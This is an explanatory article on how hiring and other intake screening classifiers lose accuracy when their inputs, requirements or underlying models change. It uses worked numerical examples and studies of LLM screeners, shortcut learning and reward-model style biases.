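# How automated screening classifiers fail when their inputs change: hiring and other high-stakes intake

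## What is a screening classifier, and what does it mean for its inputs to shift?

A screening classifier is a machine-learning system that scores or sorts applications to determine which ones a person considers further. Employers use these systems to screen résumés, and universities, hospitals and public agencies use them for other kinds of intake. They appeal to organizations that receive more applications than staff can read carefully. Goldman Sachs, for example, received 315,126 applications for its 2024 internship, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025).

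The system harms qualified applicants when it screens them out. This error is called a wrongful rejection (in statistics, a false negative), and it is hard to notice because the employer never learns how the rejected person would have done in the job.

A classifier that worked in testing can start making more of these errors when the applications change, even if nobody has changed the classifier. For example, applicants may start using new writing tools, a job board may bring in different people, or a software update may change how the system extracts text from a PDF. This is called distribution shift, which means any difference between the data developers used to build or test a classifier and the data it now receives.

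### From upload to decision

Suppose an accountant uploads a two-column PDF to an employer's careers page. A parser extracts the plain text and tries to sort it into fields such as employer, job title, dates and degrees. If the parser reads straight across the page, it joins each line of the left column to the unrelated line beside it. The later steps usually work on this extracted text rather than the original PDF.

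Many employers then apply fixed rules that can reject an applicant for a missing degree or licence, or for a gap in employment. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 study by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, found that 48% of the employers surveyed filtered out applicants for mid-level jobs who had employment gaps of more than six months. Such rules are not learned from data, so they are not screening classifiers, though the two are often part of the same software.

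Applications that pass the rules get a score, which should rise with the applicant's chance of being qualified. The employer uses the scores in one of two ways. With a threshold, every application above a set score goes forward, however many there are. With a ranked shortlist, a fixed number go forward, such as the top fifty, so an applicant's result also depends on who else applied. A recruiter opens the applications that go forward. The rest get an automatic rejection or stay unopened at the bottom of a list, which has the same effect.

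Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied a working pipeline of this sort, using the vendor pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, and a model turned their play into a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 became "recommend" and the rest "do not recommend", though some clients received finer bands, such as five tiers. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. The researchers saw the recommendations but not what each employer did next. They assume that "do not recommend" meant rejection, because positions averaged 2,404 applications each, more than people can review by hand. This assumption seems fair for high-volume hiring.

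### Four designs

**Keyword matching** is the oldest design. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) weights each word by how often it occurs in a résumé, multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n the number that contain the word. With natural logarithms, a word found in 10 of 1,000 résumés gets a factor of 4.6, and one found in 900 of them gets 0.1. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, refines this. For each word of the job posting it adds to the résumé's score

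IDF × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × length / average length))

where IDF is a rarity factor like the one above, f is the number of times the word occurs in the résumé, and k and b are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. In a résumé of average length one mention earns 1 times the rarity factor and ten mentions earn 1.96 times, so repetition soon stops paying. In a résumé twice the average length, a single mention earns only 0.71.

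Each formula takes from data only how common each word is and how long documents tend to be, so its scores aren't based on any knowledge of jobs or of people's success in them. "Qualified" here means that the résumé contains the posting's rarer words. Keyword methods may therefore fail to match "software developer" with "software engineer", as *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) points out.

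A classifier trained on past decisions learns from examples of applicants labelled by whether they got an interview or a job. The developer fits a model that separates the two groups, so applicants count as qualified if they resemble the people the employer favoured before. The meaning of a high score depends on which examples are chosen. For each client, the vendor pymetrics used the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. A high score therefore meant that someone played like the current staff and unlike the average player. Job performance affected the model only through the employer's choice of which employees to include. The same logic applies to classifiers that read résumés. Amazon abandoned a résumé tool after finding that it marked down applications containing the word "women's".

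**Embedding similarity** uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors and "developer" now matches "engineer". The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the résumé's vector u and the posting's vector v, u·v / (|u||v|). Xu and colleagues describe earlier systems that did this with GPT-4 or Gemini. The embedding model is trained on large amounts of general text and, unless someone adapts it, on no hiring outcomes. "Qualified" therefore means close to the posting in subject and phrasing, and a résumé that paraphrases the posting can score higher than one that describes harder work in other words.

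**An LLM screener** is a large language model prompted with a job description or rubric and an application. It returns a score or a choice, often with reasons. Its knowledge comes from general text and its developer's later training, and the employer supplies only what is in the prompt. AutoScreen-FW, a research system for graduate hiring in Japan, gives the model a persona (a career adviser with 25 years' experience), a rubric and a few sample résumés. The model then scores content, structure and language from 0 to 10 and gives a verdict of high or low quality. Two of the rubric's eight items concern the evidence an applicant offers, and the other six concern how the answer is built and worded, including typos and the consistent use of honorifics. This may be reasonable for a job that involves formal correspondence, but for many other jobs it makes the score depend on surface features, which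 are properties of wording and layout that can change while the applicant's qualifications stay the same.

In all four designs, the score is a proxy for a qualification that nobody has measured directly. A score's validity is how well it tracks the qualification it should measure. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) split validity into two requirements in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. The decision must depend on job-relevant qualifications and must not depend on irrelevant characteristics. A valid screener prefers an applicant who has every relevant qualification that another has plus at least one more, and it treats two applicants as equal if their relevant qualifications match. These are minimum conditions, and most real pairs of applicants don't fit neatly into either case.

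### How many employers screen this way

The best recent count comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. It reports that 39% of their organizations had AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among the largest organizations, 60% had AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026), a summary of the same survey, lists résumé screening among the common uses, along with writing job postings and matching candidates.

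So at most about 27% of organizations screen with AI, as far as HR departments know. Castleman and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters use general-purpose models without their employer's approval. The share of applications that pass through a model is probably higher than the share of organizations that use one, because large employers are more likely to use AI and also receive more applications.

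Surveys by companies that sell résumé services give larger numbers. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* (2025) summarizes a Resume.org survey in which 57% of companies used AI in hiring and 79% of those used it to review résumés, or about 45% of all the companies. A Resume Genius survey of 1,500 American hiring managers and hiring team members put the figure for résumé screening at 58%. These companies stand to gain when applicants worry about automated screening, so their figures deserve less weight than SHRM's. Even so, few of the managers they surveyed described full automation. In another Resume Genius survey, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 6% said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19% said it screened some out using rules set by people.

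A far larger figure in circulation, that about 90% of employers screen applicants with AI, goes back to *Hidden Workers*. In January and February 2020, Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, all at companies with 50 or more employees. Of these, 63% said their company had a recruiting management system, which is software that can score and filter candidates. The report then states that more than 90% of employers used "their" system to filter or rank candidates (94% for mid-level jobs and 92% for highly skilled ones). Only companies with a system can filter with it, so the 90% has to be a share of the 63%, or 58 to 59% of everyone surveyed. The filtering also includes simple rules about degrees and employment gaps, and the survey took place almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

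Later accounts dropped the qualifications. Fast Company Middle East credits the Harvard report but leaves out the condition about having the software. Bommasani and colleagues write of over 90% of American employers, although the survey covered three countries. The World Economic Forum article gives the figure and adds that some 88% of companies use AI for initial screening, with no source for either number. In *Hidden Workers*, 88% is the share of employers who believed that their process screened out qualified, highly skilled candidates for not matching the job description exactly. It is unclear whether the Forum's 88% came from that finding. Castleman and colleagues cite the Forum's article for "roughly 90%" but add the word "allegedly".

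### Counting the errors

We can define the usual measures with an invented example. An employer receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them from qualified people, and its screener passes 240 of the applications.

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not qualified | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The selection rate is the share of applicants who pass, 240/1,000 or 24%. Recall is the share of qualified applicants who pass, 160/200 or 80%. The other 40 qualified applicants, or 20%, are wrongly rejected. The false-positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants who pass, 80/800 or 10%. Precision is the share of passing applicants who are qualified, 160/240 or 67%.

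Raising the threshold lowers recall and the false-positive rate or leaves them unchanged, and it usually raises precision. Overall accuracy is of little use to an employer here because this screener is right about 88% of the time, while one that rejected everybody would be right 80% of the time.

The employer can estimate precision by interviewing the 240 people who passed. It cannot calculate recall, which requires knowing how many of the 760 rejected people were qualified. Because of this problem, known as selective labels, an employer normally lacks the measure most relevant to wrongful rejection.

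### Three kinds of shift

Here, x is the extracted text of an application, which is what the screener receives, and y is whether the applicant is qualified. P(x) is the mix of incoming applications, P(y) is the share of applicants who are qualified, and P(y|x) is the chance that an applicant with application x is qualified. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which of these quantities change.

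**Covariate shift** means that P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, an employer might start advertising near a military base and see the share of veterans among its applicants rise from 1% to 20%. A given veteran's résumé still implies the same chance of being qualified, so if the classifier estimated that chance correctly before, its scores remain correct. But a classifier trained on only a few military job titles may well have estimated it incorrectly, and that error now affects 20% of applicants instead of 1%.

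**Label shift** means that P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Qualified and unqualified applicants look as they did before, but their proportions differ. Suppose a competitor lays off its engineers, and the number of qualified people among the 1,000 applicants in the example above rises from 200 to 400. If the threshold stays the same, recall is still 80% and the false-positive rate is still 10%, because each depends only on how one group looks. Precision rises to 84% (320 of the 380 who pass), but wrongful rejections double from 40 to 80. The classifier's scores also become too low for every applicant. By Bayes' rule, the odds that any given application comes from a qualified person are now 2.7 times what they were, so a résumé that used to imply a 50% chance now implies 73%, but the classifier still outputs 50%. A developer who knows the new share of qualified applicants can correct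 the scores, because the odds change by the same factor for every application.

**Concept drift** means that P(y|x) itself changes in a way that no common factor can correct. For example, when a company moves its accounts to new software, ten years' experience with the old package is no longer a strong qualification and counts for little. The meaning of the text can also change while the job stays the same. A fluent cover letter that addresses every point of the posting may have implied hours of effort when applicants wrote their own, but may imply much less when a writing tool produces one in seconds.

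The document pipeline can also cause concept drift. Suppose a new parser drops the side column where many applicants list their skills. Before the change, a text with no skills in it mostly came from people who had none to list. Now it also comes from people who listed a dozen, but the classifier still gives it the same low score.

Real changes often combine these types. An employer can see a new mix of applicants in the applications, but when only the job's requirements have changed, the applications can look the same as they did the year before.

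## How does a change in the inputs become a wrongful rejection?

The classifier rejects an applicant whose score is below the cutoff. A new parser or a stricter model can lower a qualified person's score. The cutoff can also rise, so the employer rejects someone whose score would have passed the year before.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An employer receives 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them from qualified people. The screener's scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 2.12 for qualified applicants and 0 for unqualified ones. Recruiters have time to read 1,700 applications, so the employer sets the threshold at 1.28. About 800 qualified and 900 unqualified applicants score above it, so recall is 80%.

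**Case A** is a label shift. Another 10,000 people apply, none of them qualified. About 2,700 applicants now score above 1.28, but the recruiters still read only 1,700 applications, so the threshold rises to about 1.62. The roughly 110 qualified applicants who score between 1.28 and 1.62 now miss the shortlist, and recall falls to about 69%.

**Case B** is an example of concept drift. The employer again receives 10,000 applications, but a writing tool raises every unqualified applicant's score by 1.0. Qualified applicants' scores don't change because their applications were already good. About 4,300 applicants now score above 1.28, so the employer has to raise the threshold to about 2.11 to keep the shortlist at 1,700. Recall falls to about 50%.

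| | Threshold | Qualified passed | Unqualified passed | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1.28 | 800 | 900 | 80% |
| Case A, 1,700 places | 1.62 | 690 | 1,010 | 69% |
| Case A, old threshold | 1.28 | 800 | 1,900 | 80% |
| Case B, 1,700 places | 2.11 | 500 | 1,200 | 50% |
| Case B, old threshold | 1.28 | 800 | 3,500 | 80% |

With a fixed shortlist, an applicant passes only if fewer than 1,700 others score higher. Every unqualified applicant whose score rises enough to make the list therefore displaces someone else. In Case B the list gains 300 unqualified people and loses 300 qualified ones, although no qualified person's score has changed.

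The damage in Case B occurs because the gap between the two groups' average scores shrinks from 2.12 to 1.12. If the tool had raised everyone's score by 1.0, the threshold would have risen by 1.0 as well and the same 1,700 people would have passed. An applicant with a score of 2 used to have a 45% chance of being qualified and now has a 15% chance, while the chance for an applicant with a score of 1 only falls from 9% to 6%. The employer can recalculate these chances, but that doesn't change the order of the applicants, so the same 500 qualified people pass. To find more qualified people, the employer has to read more applications or use other evidence.

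Keeping the old threshold preserves the classifier's recall, but recruiters then have 2,700 applications to read in Case A and 4,300 in Case B. If they still have time for only 1,700 and read them in random order, they reach about 500 qualified people in Case A and 320 in Case B, fewer than with the ranked shortlist.

The employer sees little of this, because the shortlist is as long as before. The share of qualified people on it falls from 47% to 41% in Case A and to about 30% in Case B, but an employer could easily blame that on a weak year of applicants. Recruiters seem to suspect a problem. In a survey reported by Axios (2026), only 21% were "very confident" that their systems weren't weeding out qualified candidates.

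### More applicants, and different ones

Employers receive far more applications than they did five years ago. Perry's *Recruiter Productivity* (2026) analysed more than 109 million applications made through the hiring platform Ashby. Applications per hire rose from 121 in early 2021 to a peak of 319 at the end of 2024, and stood at 291 in early 2026. Over the same five years, the share of applications that led to an interview fell from 7–8% to between 3.6% and 4.7%, depending on the type of role. Perry also reports that interviewed candidates now receive offers more often than in 2021, and concludes that they are more likely to be the right fit. That may be right, but the offer rate doesn't show how many qualified people no longer get an interview.

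Most of the increase came before 2025. Britain's Institute of Student Employers (ISE) reported an average of 38 applications per graduate vacancy in 2002/3, 140 by 2024 (Personnel Today, *Competition for graduate jobs hits record high*) and 141 in 2025–26 (Times Higher Education, *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises*). Other data are mixed. LinkedIn reported a 45% rise in applications in 2025 (New York Times, cited in Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026, *Signaling in the Age of AI*), but the recruitment-software company iCIMS saw application volume drop by 10% in April 2026 and counted only 31 applicants per open role (BioSpectrum Jobs, *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals*).

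Individual employers can also differ widely from these averages. The platform Greenhouse has about 254 applicants per job, but its chief executive says in *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) that well-known companies get tens of thousands for one role, while similar but less famous ones may get very few. So a vendor that tests a screener on one client's applications may learn little about how many qualified people it would reject at another.

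Higher volume is a label shift only if the share of qualified applicants changes, and none of these figures show whether it did. Higher volume can lower recall even without a shift. Suppose applications in the worked example double to 20,000, with 2,000 from qualified people, so the mix is unchanged. With 1,700 places, recall falls to about 59%. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since 2,000 people can't fit into 1,700 places. The employer does better, with about 1,180 qualified people on its list instead of 800, but each qualified applicant is less likely to make the list.

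There is some evidence that the mix is changing too. The education charity Jisc's 2026 survey of 5,000 British students and graduates found that 13% had sent more than 100 applications, up from 8% a year earlier, according to FE News' *AI fears drive more students and graduates to make high-volume job applications*. Of those who applied for 101 to 200 roles, 66% used AI to write their CVs and cover letters, compared with 40% of those who applied for 20 or fewer. Someone who applies for 150 jobs appears in 150 employers' data, so the share of AI-written applications that a screener receives is probably higher than the share of applicants who use AI. This may be only a covariate shift, but if people who apply for many jobs are less often suited to any one of them, it is also a label shift.

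Some employers respond to a surge in applications by closing early, which shuts out qualified people who would have applied later. The energy company EDF closed its graduate scheme early after receiving 12,000 applications in three weeks, according to *AI use in CVs and interviews challenges recruiters’ efforts to assess candidates* (2026). No measure of the screener's accuracy would count the people shut out, because the screener never scored them.

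### Writing tools and file formats

Writing tools can cause concept drift of the kind in Case B. Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work, introduced a cover-letter generator in April 2023. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether its writer got a callback fell by 52% after the launch. Workers who had already written well-matched letters gained least from the tool, which fits the assumption in Case B that a writing tool helps weaker applications more.

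A new file format or parser causes covariate shift if it scrambles the text but leaves all the evidence in it. If it drops evidence, it causes concept drift, as in the earlier example of the missing skills column. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) simulated the first case. They wrote résumés for 102 synthetic candidates in 17 occupations and made a second version of each with extraction errors and lines out of order. An automatic check discarded versions that were missing required facts. Chen and Xiao then had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, score every résumé separately and compared the scores of two candidates at a time.

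The scrambling changed 47.2% of these pairwise decisions. This is the flip rate, the share of decisions that change when only the presentation of the applications changes. Both résumés in each pair were scrambled, so the model wasn't simply marking down the messier one. A parser update can therefore reorder applicants even when it affects all of them.

But a flip can correct a wrong decision, and the measure also counts changes from a tie to a preference, so the 47.2% is not an error rate. Chen and Xiao call the breakdown illustrative because this model was not clearly better than keyword matching at finding the stronger candidate. The simulation also does not show how often real parsers scramble text this badly, though extraction errors do occur in practice, for example with transcripts in medical-residency applications.

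### New job requirements

A change in what the job requires is called concept drift, and the growing demand for AI skills is the clearest current example. IBTimes UK's *UK Graduate Jobs Hit Lowest Level Since 2020* cites data from the job site Indeed showing that a record 9.4% of British job advertisements mentioned AI by the end of June 2026. HK01's *畢業生求職難！申請多56%、職位少22% Jobsdb教路CV增AI配對勝算* reports that 73% of Hong Kong employers surveyed by the job board Jobsdb said they would include AI skills in their requirements in the coming year.

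How a screener handles the change depends on its design. Jobsdb ranks applicants by how well they match what the employer is looking for, and its Hong Kong head told HK01 that if a marketing manager's job in 2027 requires AI skills, applicants who have them will score higher. A system that works from the current posting adapts as soon as the employer rewrites the posting. It may still reject people who use AI every day but don't mention it on their résumés. Until someone retrains it, a classifier trained on hires from 2022 keeps favoring whatever distinguished successful applicants that year. The figures from Britain and Hong Kong show that requirements are changing, but they don't measure how many qualified people screeners have rejected as a result.

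### Model updates

A vendor can replace the model behind a screener while the applications stay the same. A rule such as "pass everyone who scores above 70" takes the model's score as its input. After the update, an applicant who scores 70 may have a different chance of being qualified, so the update is a concept drift for that rule.

Suppose a new version of the model in the worked example scores every applicant 0.5 lower. With the threshold still at 1.28, about 630 qualified and 340 unqualified people pass, so recall drops from 80% to 63%. A ranked shortlist of 1,700 would not change, because every score falls by the same amount. An employer with a fixed threshold therefore rejects more qualified people when the model becomes stricter. With a shortlist of fixed length, qualified people can lose their places when other applicants' scores are inflated.

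A new model can be much stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models the same prompt and the same fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. In the part of the study that compared racially distinctive names, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) said yes to 91% of the profiles, GPT-4o-mini (2024) to 48%, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) to 78%. We can't tell which rate was best, because the candidates were invented and the study had no independent measure of who was qualified. Still, an employer that moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini and kept its prompt could have cut its pass rate almost in half.

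Smaller changes of model also shift scores. Xu and colleagues got higher average scores from GPT-5.1 than from GPT-5.2 for the same résumés. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared fast and slow variants that a provider offers at the same time, and Gemini's slow variant rated an underqualified résumé nearly 30 points lower than the fast variant did. A threshold chosen for one variant would not suit the other, even though the lower score may well be the better one for an underqualified résumé.

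More detailed measurements come from outside hiring. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had successive model versions score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Across five version changes, the shift in average score ranged from −133 to +125 points on a 1,000-point scale, so an employer can't assume that newer models are consistently stricter or more lenient. An employer can't always keep using the old version either, since the provider cut off access to one of Sunkavalli's models mid-study.

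Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested models as reviewers of submissions to a machine-learning conference. On 183 papers, the share rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. Stating in the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not close the gap, which was 79 points on a smaller set of papers. But the two versions largely agreed about which papers were better. On another 57 papers, their estimates of each paper's rank had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. On this evidence, a model update would do less harm to an employer that ranks applicants than to one that relies on a threshold.

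Ranking gives only partial protection, however. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, upgraded three open models to the next version and had the old and new versions score the same research proposals. The upgrades replaced 37%, 39% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Some of this turnover is probably ordinary variation between runs. The 59% came from upgrading Mistral-Small. The new version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. If that happened in hiring, the shortlist would depend mostly on how the software breaks ties, and the comments would give a recruiter no reason to suspect it.

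### When selections become training data

A one-season shift can have longer effects if the employer retrains the screener on its own results. Suppose 200 veterans apply and 100 of them are qualified. The training data contained few military job titles, and the screener passes 40 of the qualified veterans and 10 of the others. Interviewers then correctly identify the 40 as qualified.

The developer must now decide how to treat the 150 veterans whom nobody interviewed. If the developer labels them all as unsuitable, the new training data contain 40 suitable veterans out of 200, or 20%, when the true share is 50%. The next model will tend to score veterans lower. If it passes only 20 of the next 100 qualified veterans, the share in the following round of data will fall to 10%. If the developer instead leaves the rejected veterans out, 40 of the remaining 50 are suitable, or 80%, which is too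 high for veterans in general. The model also learns nothing about the kind of résumé the old screener rejected.

The same loop can arise without any record of rejections. When a vendor trains models on an employer's current staff, as pymetrics did, each new model learns partly from people the previous model recommended. An LLM screener can have the same problem if its prompt includes sample résumés from the employer's recent hires.

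A shift in the inputs makes the loop worse by adding more wrong labels. In the worked example, the screener rejected 200 of the 1,000 qualified applicants before the writing tool arrived, and 500 in Case B. If the developer labels every rejected applicant as unqualified, half of the qualified people in that year's training data have the wrong label, and the other half are the ones whose applications the old model scored highest.

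## Why do text classifiers come to rely on surface features?

Many screening scores depend partly on wording, and not only on evidence of what applicants can do, because wording was the easiest way for the model to match its training examples. A new writing tool can therefore make these scores less reliable by changing how applicants write. This is a case of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions.

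### How a phrase becomes a rule

Suppose an employer wants accountants who can prepare a company's annual accounts, and it trains a classifier on eight past applicants. For years the employer recruited at a university whose careers office put "results-driven" in its résumé template.

| Résumé | Experience | "Results-driven" | Hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Closed year-end accounts | Yes | Yes |
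| 2 | Prepared annual statements for auditors | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Took company books through audit | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Ran year-end close | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Entered invoices | No | No |
| 6 | Filed expense receipts | No | No |
| 7 | Answered supplier queries | No | No |
| 8 | Assisted with year-end accounts | No | No |

Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the last column. A rule that checks only for "results-driven" gets all eight right. No single word in the experience column gets more than five right. "Year-end", for example, misses résumés 2 and 3 and wrongly passes résumé 8. The employer wants to pass anyone who has prepared annual accounts, and that rule also gets all eight right. To follow it, though, the model would have to learn that four differently worded lines describe the same work, which would not make its predictions on these résumés any more accurate. A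 real classifier combines many words, so "results-driven" would probably get a large weight rather than determine the prediction alone.

The developer then tests the classifier on other résumés from the same years. The phrase is correlated with hiring in those résumés too, so a classifier that relies on it scores well, and the developer can't tell from the accuracy which rule the classifier follows.

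The next spring, the careers office drops the phrase from its template. Accountants like the first four now apply without it, and the classifier rejects them. This is only a covariate shift for someone who reads the whole résumé, but a classifier that depends on the phrase fails as it would under concept drift, because the phrase no longer predicts the right decision as it did before.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by which tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training examples and fail on held-back data. Shortcuts also work on held-back data but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all three. In one demonstration, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions,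 so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve this, because surface features co-occur with the labels in the larger sample too. Once a simple cue separates the classes, further learning also does little to reduce training error as it is usually measured. Geirhos and colleagues draw mostly on image recognition, and they accept that people decide which rule a model is meant to learn. An employer likewise has to say what counts as a qualification before anyone can call a feature a shortcut.

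### Labels that record something other than ability

A surface feature can predict the label because the label is a proxy label, a poor stand-in for ability. If recruiters liked a certain style of résumé, the label "hired" partly reflects that preference, and a model that accurately predicts their decisions will reproduce it. Testing the model on new applicants won't reveal this if the same recruiters supply the new labels. Length of employment is another proxy, and *Fairness Is Not Enough* points out that it can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to how well people work.

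Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is the best-known example of a biased screener. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on accounts from anonymous insiders, and much about the tool remains unknown. Amazon began the project in 2014, and a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different job functions and locations. The models learned from ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, mostly by men, and recognized about 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed. They favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and marked down the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon neutralized those terms, but that didn't rule out bias from others. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

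Dastin doesn't say what outcome the models learned to predict, so it is unclear why they penalized the word "women's". A shortage of women among the applicants wouldn't by itself explain the penalty, because if Amazon had hired women and men at the same rate, a model trained on its hiring decisions would have had no basis for penalizing the word. The penalty could have arisen because Amazon hired women at a lower rate, or because the models scored how closely applicants resembled typical past applicants or employees. Goodman, in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, favors the resemblance explanation, but this is an inference, since she writes that few Amazon engineers had "presumably" attended the women's colleges. Geirhos and colleagues state that the tool learned from past human decisions and that removing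 names would not have helped, but Dastin reported neither.

We also don't know whether anyone missed out on a job because of the tool. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random by the time Amazon shut it down.

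Classifiers can come to rely on surface features even when their training labels are accurate. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. Each began with a sentence that named the person's occupation. The researchers removed this sentence and trained three kinds of classifier to predict the occupation from the rest. The simplest used only which words were present, another averaged word embeddings, and the third was a neural network that processed the words in order.

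The simplest classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. As a result, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the lower its recall for women tended to be compared with its recall for men, with a correlation of 0.85.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The gaps between men and women shrank, but the correlation fell only to 0.74. A separate neural network could still guess gender correctly from the remaining text for 68% of the biographies, compared with 50% by chance. Without the pronouns, the occupation network also gave more weight to the word "women".

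Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences, since men and women may specialize differently within an occupation. Recognizing a surgeon is also easier than deciding which surgeon to hire. Still, the study is good evidence that an employer can't remove this kind of bias just by deleting the obvious words, which is close to what Amazon tried.

### Coincidences and skewed samples

A word can also predict the label by luck. Suppose an employer hired half of the people in its training data, and a certain word appears in 20 of the résumés. If the word has nothing to do with hiring, there is a 2% chance that at least 15 of those 20 people were hired. With 5,000 such words, about 100 will appear to predict hiring this well. Testing them on a fresh sample exposes most of these coincidences. Amazon's design, with 500 models and 50,000 terms, made them likely. They may help explain the random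 results, but Dastin doesn't report how many résumés each model learned from.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test that allows for the number of words. Suppose a word appears n times, a share p of those appearances has a given label, and the share would be q if the word were uninformative. The test calculates

z = (p − q) / √(q(1 − q)/n)

and flags the word only if z is too high to be a likely coincidence anywhere in the vocabulary. In the example above, z is 2.2. At the 1% significance level that Gardner and colleagues use, a vocabulary of 5,000 words requires about 4.6.

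More data removes coincidences, but it can't fix a skewed way of collecting examples. Suppose 200 past applicants used the university's template and the employer hired 100 of them. If the employer later loses half of the rejected applicants' files, 100 of the remaining 150 files belong to people it hired, so the hiring rate for applicants who used the template appears to be 67% instead of 50%. If a share r of the rejected applicants' files is missing, the apparent rate in this example is 1/(2 − r). An employer that collects ten times as many files in the same way will get 67% again and be more confident in it.

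Gardner and colleagues also argue more broadly that understanding language is what they call a competency problem, in which no single feature gives any information about the label and only combinations of features do. They conclude that every correlation between one word and the label is spurious. The word "amazing" is common in favorable film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can be sarcastic or follow a "not".

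This claim is too strong for hiring. The name of a required licence is a simple feature of a résumé, and good evidence that the applicant holds the licence. Gardner and colleagues accept that counting "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. An employer can use their test to find which words to examine, but still has to decide which are legitimate evidence.

### Preferences that come with a language model

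An LLM screener has biases about writing style even if it was never given the employer's past decisions. One source of these biases is human feedback. Developers ask people to choose the better of two answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 such choices from a widely used dataset. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The paper also tested four reward models trained on the full dataset, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12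 with people's choices. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from those of the human majority more than half the time.

The vagueness result matters most for screening because weak résumés, like the vague answers, often make many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For lists, the reward models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time, since people like lists too. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra examples in which the exaggerated version lost, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, which supports the view that the training data cause part of the problem.

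Finished language models show similar preferences when they judge text. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly favored the formatted version. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown more often than prose by 76 percentage points, and GPT-4o by only 10. Formatting can make text easier to read, so Soumik also had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four models. That gap is large, though two people are too few to establish what readers in general prefer.

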